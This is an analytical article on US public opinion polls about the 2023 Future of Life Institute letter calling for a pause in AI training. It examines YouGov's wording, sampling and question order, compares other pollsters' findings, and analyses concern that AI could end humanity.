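# The YouGov polls on the 2023 AI pause letter and what they show about its reception

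## What did the letter ask for, and what did YouGov ask the public?

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Twelve days later the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults three questions about AI. YouGov (2023) found that 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 46% said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. These are the best-known figures on how the American public responded to the letter.

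Both figures should be read with caution. Respondents learned from the pause question itself that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter, and what those leaders feared. The pause described in the question was also much vaguer than the one FLI had proposed. The question about the end of the human race came immediately afterwards, when respondents had just read about those fears. YouGov ran a follow-up survey of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April to test whether wording and question order had produced the answers. Below, "the first poll" means the survey of 3 April and "the second poll" means the follow-up.

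### The letter and what became of it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The letter says the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include every key actor, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs cannot arrange this quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Developers would meanwhile work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and several other measures that would take longer than six months.

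The letter's reasons for a pause go well beyond catastrophe. It asks whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and whether people should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". It also asks about "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity and about losing control of civilization. It never mentions human extinction by name.

The request was narrow. The signatories deny that they want "a pause on AI development in general". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, adds that companies could keep selling systems already on the market, and that the call concerns only "a very small pool of actors". It is less clear about what "more powerful" means. It suggests using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it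 does not name one.

On 29 March, when press coverage began, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) listed Musk, Wozniak and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and later passed 30,000. Someone had shared it before its embargo ended, and pranksters added some people to the early list who had not signed.

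Critics responded to the letter within hours. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on Twitter and said it was unrealistic unless governments enforced it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter would feed hype about AI and make it harder to deal with existing harms. The linguist Emily Bender objected on similar grounds.

No major lab paused. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, accused the companies of "recklessly rushing" ahead. Half a year later, in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) judged that they had, if anything, sped up. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that several leading AI executives now back a coordinated slowdown. The institute's president, Max Tegmark,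 told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing one. By that standard, the labs' refusal does not settle whether the letter failed, and it makes sense to look at public opinion as well.

### How YouGov polls

YouGov takes its respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, any adult living in the United States may join, and members earn points they can eventually exchange for a little money. YouGov selects members for each survey and then weights their answers. For example, if a sample has too few people without a college degree, their answers count for more, so that the weighted sample resembles the population on that trait.

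This is different from a probability sample, in which the pollster selects people at random and everyone has a known chance of selection. The difference matters for the margin of error, which is how far chance in sampling would usually move a result. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). With 1,000 respondents, the formula gives 3.1 percentage points, close to the 3% that YouGov reports for the second poll. With 20,810, it gives about 0.7 points, before any allowance for weighting.

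Chance therefore hardly matters in the first poll, but a large sample does not reduce other kinds of error. YouGov lists several, including question wording, differences in who tends to take surveys, and respondents who answer to make themselves look good. Weighting cannot correct an imbalance on a trait that the pollster leaves out of the weights. HuffPost's *Methodology*, written for polls that the news site ran jointly with YouGov, contains the same warning. Familiarity with AI could easily be such a trait. People who answer online surveys for points may well use AI tools more than other Americans of the same age, race, education and party, and weights based on those traits would not correct for the difference.

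Pollsters disagree about whether an opt-in poll should carry a margin of error. The pollster Gary Langer opposes it, quoting the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the profession's main body in the United States, which calls such a margin "misleading" (Langer 2026). Gallup is milder, noting that the association has published ways of calculating one while cautioning that its value is limited. HuffPost defended YouGov's practice, arguing that random variation affects these samples as it does any other. For the April polls, it seems safest to read the margin only as a guide to how far a figure might move if YouGov drew another sample from the same panel in the same way.

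YouGov used that panel differently in the two polls. The first has the format of YouGov's Daily Questions, three topical questions that the company puts to a large number of panelists on most weekdays. It weights these answers by age, gender, race, education and political party. Visitors to its website can also answer, but the company excludes their answers from the final figures. YouGov asked the questions and published the results on the same day, 3 April.

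YouGov used sample matching for the second poll. According to YouGov's *YG Matching and weighting basic description 2024* (2026), the pollster draws a random "target sample" from the population, then finds one or more panel members who resemble each person in it. In April 2023 the target sample came from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government survey. YouGov balanced it by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. The weights then included some factors that the Daily Questions leave out, such as whether people voted in 2020 and for whom.

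This probably gave the second poll a better political and demographic balance, though it had only a twentieth as many respondents. They were still not a random sample, because the questions went to the panel members who most closely matched the people in the target sample, rather than to those people themselves, and the panel members had all chosen to join.

### The three questions of 3 April

YouGov began by asking how likely it was that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". YouGov recorded 57% who thought this likely and 23% who thought it unlikely. Another 6% said that AI already was more intelligent, and 15% were unsure. (Rounding takes the total to 101%.)

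Next, YouGov told respondents that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed a letter asking researchers to pause work on "certain large-scale AI systems" around the world for at least six months. It added that the signatories feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether respondents would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". 41% strongly supported a pause and 28% somewhat supported it, for a total of 69%. Another 9% somewhat opposed it, 4% strongly opposed it, and 18% were unsure.

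Last, YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Another 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not concerned at all and 13% were unsure. The split was fairly close, at 46% to 40%, whereas supporters of the pause had outnumbered opponents by more than five to one.

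YouGov's introduction was a reasonable one-sentence summary of the letter, although it called the signatories "technology leaders" when they included historians, economists and a former presidential candidate, and it said they had addressed researchers when they had addressed labs. The question that followed had a bigger problem, because "some kinds of AI development" was too vague. FLI wanted to stop training runs above the level of GPT-4, which only a handful of companies could attempt, but a respondent might have been thinking of chatbots in schools, faked videos or military drones. Someone who wanted ChatGPT switched off for six months would count as a supporter, although FLI's pause would have left it running.

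YouGov's question also didn't mention enforcement. FLI had asked for a voluntary pause with a government moratorium as a fallback, and Ng had attacked the plan over enforcement. The 69% who answered "support" could include both people who wanted a government ban and people who liked the idea of a truce among companies but opposed a ban. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the public supported or opposed a moratorium.

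YouGov also did not ask whether respondents had heard of the letter, and instead described it to them. Press coverage was five days old, so some of the 20,810 had surely read about the letter, while others first learned of it from the questionnaire. The answers can't be separated by group. The poll shows how people responded to a brief description of the letter, but not how many already knew about it or had changed their minds because of it.

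### What YouGov changed for the second poll

The first poll drew criticism on social media and in the press, and YouGov says that it used some of this feedback in designing the second. It made these changes:

- It dropped the question about AI becoming more intelligent than people, and moved the pause to a point after the questions on extinction.
- It began with the end of humanity from any cause, asking how likely this was within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about it.
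- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity before it asked about concern, and it put the question about concern only to people who had not called that outcome "impossible".
- It set AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction: nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic, climate change, an act of God, an asteroid, a global inability to have children and an alien invasion.
- It surveyed adult citizens, where the first poll had covered all adults.

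YouGov explained that it did not want to force respondents to assume that AI could end humanity, or to let talk of a pause and "profound risks" turn them against AI before they answered. It also randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the pause question to see whether the original wording had swayed people.

That last step was the only proper experiment in the design. When a pollster randomly assigns wordings within one survey, any difference in the answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the wording. The extinction questions had no such control. Between the two polls, YouGov changed their order, their format and the questions around them, and it sampled a slightly different population several days later. Comparing the polls therefore cannot isolate the effect of any one change, and two changes could even have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

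The new order may well also have made a pause sound more attractive, because people in the second poll reached it after a run of questions about the end of humanity, some of them about AI. In the first poll, they considered the pause after a single question about machine intelligence. All three versions of the pause question kept the phrase "some kinds of AI development", so the experiment could not show how many Americans would have backed the narrower pause that FLI asked for.

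## Did the wording produce the majority for a pause?

On 5 April 2023, two days after the first poll, Peter Wildeford pointed out what he thought was a serious problem with its pause question. The question mentioned 1,000 technology leaders who wanted a pause, and their fears, but nobody who disagreed. Wildeford, who had co-founded a think tank that runs its own polls on AI, expected this to push people towards "support" and thought a better question would have put both sides. He also called the survey great and YouGov a reputable company.

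Within a week, YouGov tested a question that didn't mention the letter, and a majority still supported a pause. The wording therefore doesn't seem to have produced the majority, but it may have added a few points, and 69% was the highest support any poll found for a six-month pause in 2023.

### YouGov's three wordings

In the second poll, YouGov randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the pause question. The first asked about a six-month pause without mentioning the letter, and 57% supported it and 22% opposed it. With the original wording, support was 61% and opposition 19%. The third version added a sentence to the original wording about critics who said that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring great social and economic benefits. Support was 60% and opposition 20%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for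 the versions it had tried.

Other writers often quote the bare version as 58% to 23%. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list kept by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the same figures. The one-point difference is probably due to rounding and does not affect anything below. For example, if 30.6% strongly supported a pause and 26.6% somewhat supported one, the rounded figures would add up to 58%, but the exact total of 57.2% would round to 57%.

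The size of the groups matters more. YouGov's article doesn't give it, but an even split of 1,000 people would put about 333 in each. By the usual formula, each percentage then has a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin for a difference between two groups is larger, because chance affects both of them:

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/333 + 0.61 × 0.39/333) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 points

The original wording drew 4 points more support than the bare one, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The true effect of the preamble could therefore be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 11. Adding the critics lowered support by 1 point, with a similar margin. These results are compatible with no effect, but also with one large enough to matter to a pollster.

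If the preamble raised support by 5 points, an experiment of this size, with 333 people per group, would give a statistically significant result only about one time in four. For a 10-point effect, it would do so about three times in four. YouGov's experiment is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, such as one that turned a minority into a majority, but weak evidence against a modest one.

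The test may also have understated the effect because all three groups had already answered questions about whether AI would end humanity. After that, a mention of "profound risks to society and humanity" can't have added much. The same preamble might have made a bigger difference in a survey that opened with the pause question. The 57% has a similar problem, since the bare question contained no arguments but respondents had spent the previous few minutes on human extinction.

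The third version was also less balanced than it looks. It gave the number and profession of the supporters but not of the critics. It also left out the best-known objections to the letter: Ng's point that a pause was unrealistic without government enforcement, and Narayanan and Bender's complaint that the letter fed hype. Those objections might have persuaded some people who were unmoved by a general remark about economic benefits.

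YouGov found that on all three wordings, people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. If YouGov's opt-in panel has too many AI users, the polls probably understate how many Americans had no view, but it is less clear that they overstate the lead for a pause.

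### The fall from 69% to 61%

The original wording appeared in both polls, and support for a pause was 8 points lower in the second. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The first poll was so large that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the roughly 333 people in the second, and the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points. Weighting would widen that margin somewhat, but it would have to more than double the variance for the margin to reach 8 points. There are four other obvious candidates.

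The second poll left out non-citizens, but this can explain very little. Even if one in ten adults were non-citizens and all of them supported a pause, including them would raise support only from 61% to about 65%.

The timing of the polls seems a somewhat unlikely explanation for the drop in support. YouGov notes that it ran the first poll shortly after the letter came out. By 7 April critics had had a few more days to make their case, and some of the early excitement may have passed. But the later polls described below show that support didn't keep falling over the summer, so news coverage would have had to cause the whole drop in about a week and then have no further effect.

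The extinction questions that came before the pause question in the second poll may have raised support for a pause, or lowered it. Respondents had just considered AI alongside nuclear weapons and world war, which worried far more of them, and this may have made AI seem less urgent. They also hadn't been asked about AI becoming more intelligent than people. That question came just before the pause question in the first poll and may have made some respondents more wary.

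YouGov also used its panel differently in the two polls, and people who answer three topical questions on the day may differ from people who complete a longer survey. But concern about AI ending humanity was 46% in both polls. If the first sample had been more alarmed about AI, that figure should have fallen too, although YouGov had also changed that question's setting.

Order and sampling seem the most likely causes of the fall, but the two polls differ in too many ways to settle it. The fall matters for Wildeford's objection because the same wording produced results 8 points apart in the two polls, while three different wordings within one poll produced results only 4 points apart. The way YouGov ran the first poll is at least as much a reason for caution about the 69% as the mention of 1,000 technology leaders.

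### A second pollster puts both sides

Wildeford's think tank ran a poll later in April. Its report, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Wildeford reviewed the draft of the report.

The question was based on YouGov's but presented the two sides more evenly. It referred to "some" technology leaders signing the letter, without mentioning 1,000, and included a short statement of the opposite view from "other technology leaders". These choices were meant to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants. The wording was closer to what Wildeford had asked for than YouGov's third version, because it attributed both views to technology leaders.

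Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents through Prolific, an online pool of people who take part in studies. Of 2,523 who started, 2,444 consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks. Such a pool doesn't mirror the country, so the researchers used multilevel regression and poststratification. They built a model of how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place. They used it to predict answers for every combination of those traits, then weighted each prediction by how common that combination is among US adults. As a check, they tried weights that accounted for how often people use the internet, and the results hardly changed.

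In Rethink Priorities' poll, support was 9 points lower than with YouGov's balanced wording, and opposition was 5 points higher. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral framing might be the reason. The answer options probably contributed too. YouGov had offered only support, opposition or "not sure", so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side or say they weren't sure. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral option, and one person in five chose it.

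However, the neutral option can't easily explain the whole gap. In YouGov's balanced version, 20% took no side, compared with 24% in the Rethink Priorities poll, counting both neutral and "don't know" answers. If all 4 extra points had come from supporters, support would have dropped from 60% to 56% and opposition would have stayed at 20%. Instead, support was 51% and opposition 25%. The remaining 5 points seem to have gone to the opposition. This could be because the opposition's arguments were better presented, or because Prolific's users differed from YouGov's panel in some way the model didn't correct.

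Support exceeded opposition in every group that Rethink Priorities examined. The oldest respondents seemed the most supportive. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and people who expected AI to do more good than harm were also especially likely to oppose one. Views on a pause didn't differ noticeably by party, although Democrats were keener than others on a federal regulator for AI. The researchers wondered whether respondents had pictured a voluntary pause by companies, without government involvement.

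The date of this poll is slightly uncertain. The web version of the report gives 14 April in its summary and 21 April in its account of the method. The PDF of 22 May has 14 April in a passage where the web version has 21 April, which makes the earlier date a bit more likely. Either way, the poll came no more than two weeks after YouGov's second one.

### Pauses, laws and bans

All of these questions asked about a pause without saying who would impose it. Polls on stricter measures got different answers.

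The best evidence comes from a survey of 1,001 voters in July 2023. YouGov carried it out for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, as Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) confirms. It's useful because the same people answered several questions about slowing AI, so differences between the answers can't come from differences between samples. AI Impacts lists these results:

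- 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up, after reading brief arguments.
- 72% wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI, and 12% wanted it to go faster.
- 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 26% disagreed.
- 49% supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", and 25% opposed it.

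Support was 33 points lower for the legal pause than for the mildest statement. The wordings differ in other ways too, and an advocacy group chose the questions, but people clearly liked caution in general more than any definite way of enforcing it. The legal pause is also closer than YouGov's April questions to the government moratorium that FLI wanted as a fallback. About twice as many people supported the legal pause as opposed it, though supporters were not quite a majority.

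A temporary ban had even less support. In late April 2023 the polling company Ipsos asked whether the government should forbid Americans to use AI until people understood it better, and 44% were in favour. Such a ban would have gone much further than the letter, since FLI was content for companies to keep selling their existing systems.

The lowest figure comes from just before the letter. On 19 March the polling company Public First asked 2,052 people about several possible policies, and only 24% thought banning new research into AI was a good idea, while 48% thought it was a bad one. Public First had described a ban with no end date, which seems a better explanation for the gap with later polls than the letter changing the minds of a third of the country within weeks.

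The table compares these results with those of the April polls. The number of people who took no side differs between polls, so the last column gives supporters as a share of those who took a side.

| Measure | Date | Support | Oppose | Supporters among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, original wording, first poll | April 2023 | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| Six-month pause, original wording, second poll | April 2023 | 61% | 19% | 76% |
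| Six-month pause, with critics' arguments | April 2023 | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Six-month pause, bare question | April 2023 | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Pause on AI research, both sides' arguments | April 2023 | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | July 2023 | 49% | 25% | 66% |
| Ban on new AI research | March 2023 | 24% | 48% | 33% |

Giving a pause legal force seems to have reduced support only a little, since the result is almost the same as for the question that presented both sides. Support is much lower for a ban than for a pause, a far larger difference than any of YouGov's preambles produced. This fits the letter's statement that it wasn't calling for a halt to AI development in general.

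The choice of answers also matters here. When Public First asked about the pace of AI development, 33% wanted to slow it, less than half the share in the AI Policy Institute's survey four months later, and 11% wanted to speed it up. But Public First let people choose to continue at about the same pace, and 39% did. Without that middle option, many of that 39% would presumably have picked "slow down".

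### The pause question after April 2023

YouGov asked about a six-month pause at least twice more that year. According to AI Impacts, 56% supported it and 20% opposed it in June, in a survey of 2,000 people. In August the figures were 58% and 19%, among 1,000 citizens. Both are very close to the result for the bare question in April. Strong support rose from 30% to 36% between June and August, though a change in the sample could account for some of that. (AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) misprints the 36% as 58%, which is the total for strong and moderate support.)

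These results make the bare question look fairly trustworthy. AI Impacts lists deepfakes, regulation and AI's effects on society among the topics of the August survey, but not extinction. If the extinction questions had greatly inflated support in April, support would probably have been lower in August.

AI Impacts' list, last updated in January 2024, contains no later repeat of the six-month question, so there is no clean measure of whether support for the same pause has grown or shrunk since. Answers to a YouGov question on regulation suggest that opinion has been stable. In August 2023, 78% wanted more regulation of AI, and YouGov (2026) found 75% in the spring of 2026, with much the same answer options.

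Later polls asked about other kinds of pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured one in the summer of 2025, with 16% opposed and 17% not sure. That is 9 points higher than YouGov's figure from two years earlier, but it is weak evidence that support rose, because the questions differed. Verasight asked about pausing systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. This is a more alarming target and a more reasonable-sounding condition than YouGov's six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Verasight also told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the idea and mentioned no opponents, so Wildeford's complaint applies to this question too.

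Future of Life Institute (2025), a survey from the letter's publisher, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development. FLI has an interest in the result, but its figure for a pause is close to Verasight's. Again, the condition accounts for some of the support, because it's hard to object to requiring proof of safety.

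Most recent polls have asked about speed instead. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* on 9–11 May 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. In a YouGov poll three weeks later, 65% said "too quickly", 22% "about the right pace" and 1% "too slowly".

The apparent 6-point fall in under a month probably isn't real. The first set of answers adds up to 100% and the second to only 88%, which suggests that the first poll had no "not sure" option or that YouGov left those answers out. Among people who gave one of the three main answers in the second poll, 74% chose "too quickly", slightly more than the 71% in the first. Pew Research Center (2026) had offered "not sure" in February, and 16% chose it. Excluding them raises the share who chose "too quickly" from 63% to 75%.

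The newest of these figures is also the best answer to doubts about opt-in panels, because it comes from a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by probability sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. The 64% is within a point of YouGov's second result. However, the parties have moved apart on this question. In the September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly", whereas Rethink Priorities had found no clear party divide over a pause in 2023.

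Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to stop it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, but neither option mentioned a pause. Much like the polls of 2023, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI, but not to stop it.

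## What did the worry about human extinction measure?

The other well-known finding from the first poll was that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov got the same result when it asked again a week later. This figure is harder to interpret than the support for a pause. It probably shows that nearly half of Americans found the idea worrying once a pollster had raised it. Far fewer expected AI to wipe out humanity within their lifetimes, and most gave AI little thought day to day.

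### Three ways to be "concerned"

YouGov asked how concerned people were "about the possibility" of AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could interpret this in at least three ways, as asking how probable they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it. Someone who put the chance at one in a million could reasonably say "very concerned" because the end of humanity would be a catastrophe, while someone else might think it quite likely in a few centuries and not feel anxious about it.

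A commenter on an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, made the same criticism of the first poll. The commenter added that people don't take survey questions literally, but guess what the pollster wants to know and think about what their answer implies about them. The commenter therefore expected some people to choose "very concerned" just to say that extinction would be very bad, which would raise the figure slightly.

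### The second poll and its nine threats

The 46% in YouGov's second poll included 18% who were very concerned and 28% who were somewhat concerned. Another 10% had already said that AI could not possibly end the human race.

The share who were not concerned did rise, from 40% in the first poll to 47%, according to AI Impacts. About as many people were now unconcerned as concerned. The 47% must include people who had called the outcome impossible, since the three figures would otherwise add up to more than 100%. Asking about likelihood first, with "impossible" as an option, may have helped some unsure people decide they weren't worried.

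AI ranked fifth of the nine threats by concern. Nuclear weapons and world war each worried 66% of people, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. The threats ranked below AI were an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%).

YouGov also asked how likely each threat was to end humanity, and AI ranked lower on that list. It came seventh, ahead of only infertility and aliens, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to end humanity. The two rankings differ most for an act of God, which 62% thought likely but only 42% were concerned about. Respondents evidently weren't just reporting probabilities when they said how concerned they were, which supports the complaint about ambiguity.

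The result for aliens gives a rough idea of how readily people express concern in this format. A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, only 2% chose aliens.

YouGov noticed an inconsistency in its own data. Before naming any threat, it asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. When it asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. At least 23% of the sample must therefore have expressed concern about extinction from nuclear weapons but not about extinction in general, even though the first concern implies the second.

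YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more probable than a general one that includes it. It concluded that naming a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. Question order may also have contributed, because the general question came first and people may have grown more worried as the survey went on. Either way, the questionnaire produced some of the concern. The 3-point gap for AI is small, but the much larger gap for nuclear weapons makes it hard to dismiss as chance.

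### Did people have a view at all?

On 10 April, the podcast of the poll-analysis site FiveThirtyEight discussed whether the extinction question was a good use of polling. On the effective altruists' forum, one commenter argued that people will always give an answer about an idea they know nothing about. The commenter thought these pseudo-opinions, made up on the spot, were easy to sway and would not affect how anyone voted. Another commenter compared them with answers to surveys on climate change. More than half of young people in one survey had said that humanity was doomed, but support for European green parties had not surged.

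The replies accepted much of this. One said most people have no firm beliefs on most topics, so YouGov hadn't missed a truer underlying opinion. On this view, the poll was still useful as a sign of how the public would react if AI became a prominent issue, and it might encourage policymakers to act. A reply from Rethink Priorities said good methods exist for polling on obscure issues, but YouGov hadn't used them very well.

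The commenter who warned of pseudo-opinions was probably right about many individual answers, but the results weren't random. YouGov got 46% twice with quite different questionnaires, and concern varied consistently with age. The bigger problem is that the answers could reflect general unease about AI or the future rather than any view on extinction. Rethink Priorities found evidence of general unease about AI. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry about it, and this expectation predicted worry better than a belief in extinction did.

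Separately, a commenter on the forum objected that YouGov's opt-in panel misses people who are offline or uncomfortable online. The commenter guessed that people who are comfortable with the internet worry more about AI, but could imagine the opposite. They cited Sturgis and Kuha, who reported in 2022 that YouGov's estimate of problem gambling in Britain was far higher than estimates from random samples.

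The second poll gives this objection some support. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If the sample had 10 percentage points too many frequent users and 10 too few people who never used AI, the overall figure would be too high by 0.10 × (63 − 37), or 2.6 points. That would explain only a small part of the 46%.

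Other evidence points the other way. Rethink Priorities found that people who used the internet less were, if anything, more concerned about AI. In January 2023, two months before the letter, Monmouth University telephoned a random sample of 805 adults, and 55% were worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. People worry more easily about a threat than about extinction, and Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have sounded sinister. Still, the random sample was at least as worried as YouGov's panel, so the panel can't be the main source of the worry.

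### Likelihood and daily worry, asked separately

Rethink Priorities' April poll split the question into parts, first asking how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. An estimated 27% of adults didn't worry at all and 44% worried only a little, for a total of 72% when added before rounding. Another 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs, so the share who regularly worried about extinction must have been smaller.

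The researchers then asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. They estimated that 9% of adults thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". YouGov's 44% is much higher, but YouGov set no time limit, so people could count a disaster thousands of years away. The answer options also differed, so someone who chose "only slightly likely" in Rethink Priorities' poll might have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's.

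To check whether respondents were hiding their fears to avoid looking foolish, Rethink Priorities asked them what share of Americans would call human extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who said so themselves. Respondents may have been slightly reluctant to admit their own views, or they may have overestimated how worried others were.

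When respondents had to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and only 4% picked AI, the fewest for any of the five named threats. A single-choice question can hide a lot of concern, because AI could in principle be almost everyone's second choice. YouGov's August 2025 question largely avoided this problem by allowing three choices. In that poll, 16% included AI, which put it fifth behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%).

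### A median of 1% or 15%

Two pollsters asked for a probability in 2023 and got very different answers. Public First (2023) asked about the risk that an advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, and offered six answers. It found:

- 25% chose 1 in 10,000.
- 9% chose 1 in 1,000.
- 11% chose 1 in 100.
- 12% chose 1 in 10.
- 7% chose 1 in 2.
- 7% chose more than 1 in 2.
- 28% didn't know.

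The median is 1%, excluding people who didn't know. In June, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked people for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, and estimated a median answer of 15% and a mean of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. A minority who gave very high answers pulled up the mean.

The answer options probably explain much of the difference. Half of Public First's options were 1% or lower, which may have made 1% look like a moderate answer. People who write their own number get no such hint, and few are used to distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100. The time periods in the questions can't explain the gap, because Public First asked about a longer period and still got the lower figure.

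The perceived risk of extinction seems unlikely to have risen fifteenfold between the Public First survey, taken before the letter, and the Rethink Priorities survey in early June. The share of people who worried little or not at all day to day fell only from 72% in April to 68% in June. Opinion might still have changed somewhat. Between the surveys, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by leading AI researchers and executives, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Rethink Priorities showed its respondents this statement in the same survey, which may have pushed up their estimates.

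AI Impacts called such results "striking but misleading", and argued that people's true estimates must be much lower than 15% because they saw several other risks as bigger. This argument is reasonable if people hold consistent probabilities, but YouGov's question about extinction from any cause suggests that many don't. In that case, neither 1% nor 15% is the public's real estimate.

The wording of the answer options can have a similar effect. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 survey of voters, 76% expressed at least some concern about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race. The options were "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all" concerned, so three of the four counted as concern, whereas YouGov had offered two options for concern and two for lack of it. A third of the voters chose "somewhat", and some of them might well have chosen "not very concerned" if it had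 been offered.

### Younger people worried more but wanted a pause less

In the second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Rethink Priorities likewise found that older people were less inclined to think extinction from AI was at all likely, but its oldest respondents seemed the most supportive of a pause. In June, adults aged 18 to 24 were also the most likely to disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement, although most of them agreed with it.

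Much of young people's extra worry about AI may have come from a greater worry about extinction in general. Among those under 30, 62% were concerned about humanity ending from any cause, compared with 29% of the oldest group. The age gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasion as for AI, though there was none for nuclear weapons or world war.

Young people also use AI more, so they would have more reason to oppose a pause if they thought it would affect the tools they use. Older people could favour a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as worries about jobs or fraud, or a dislike of rapid change. Fear of superhuman machines is an unlikely reason, because older people were more sceptical than young people that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans.

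After controlling for age and other traits, Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely also supported a pause more strongly. Among people of similar age, fear of extinction therefore seems to have gone with support for a pause, while something else seems to have made older people more supportive overall. It would be a mistake to treat the 46% as the core of the majority for a pause.

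### The extinction question since 2023

YouGov has repeated its question several times. The surveys after April 2023 come from YouGov (2023) for November of that year, YouGov for March 2024, and YouGov and YouGov (2025) for the two in 2025. For the survey of late 2024, the 36% comes from Nanji, in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Not concerned |
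|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% | 40% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 46% | 47% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% | 47% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 15% | 39% | 44% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% | – |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 37% | 49% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% | – |

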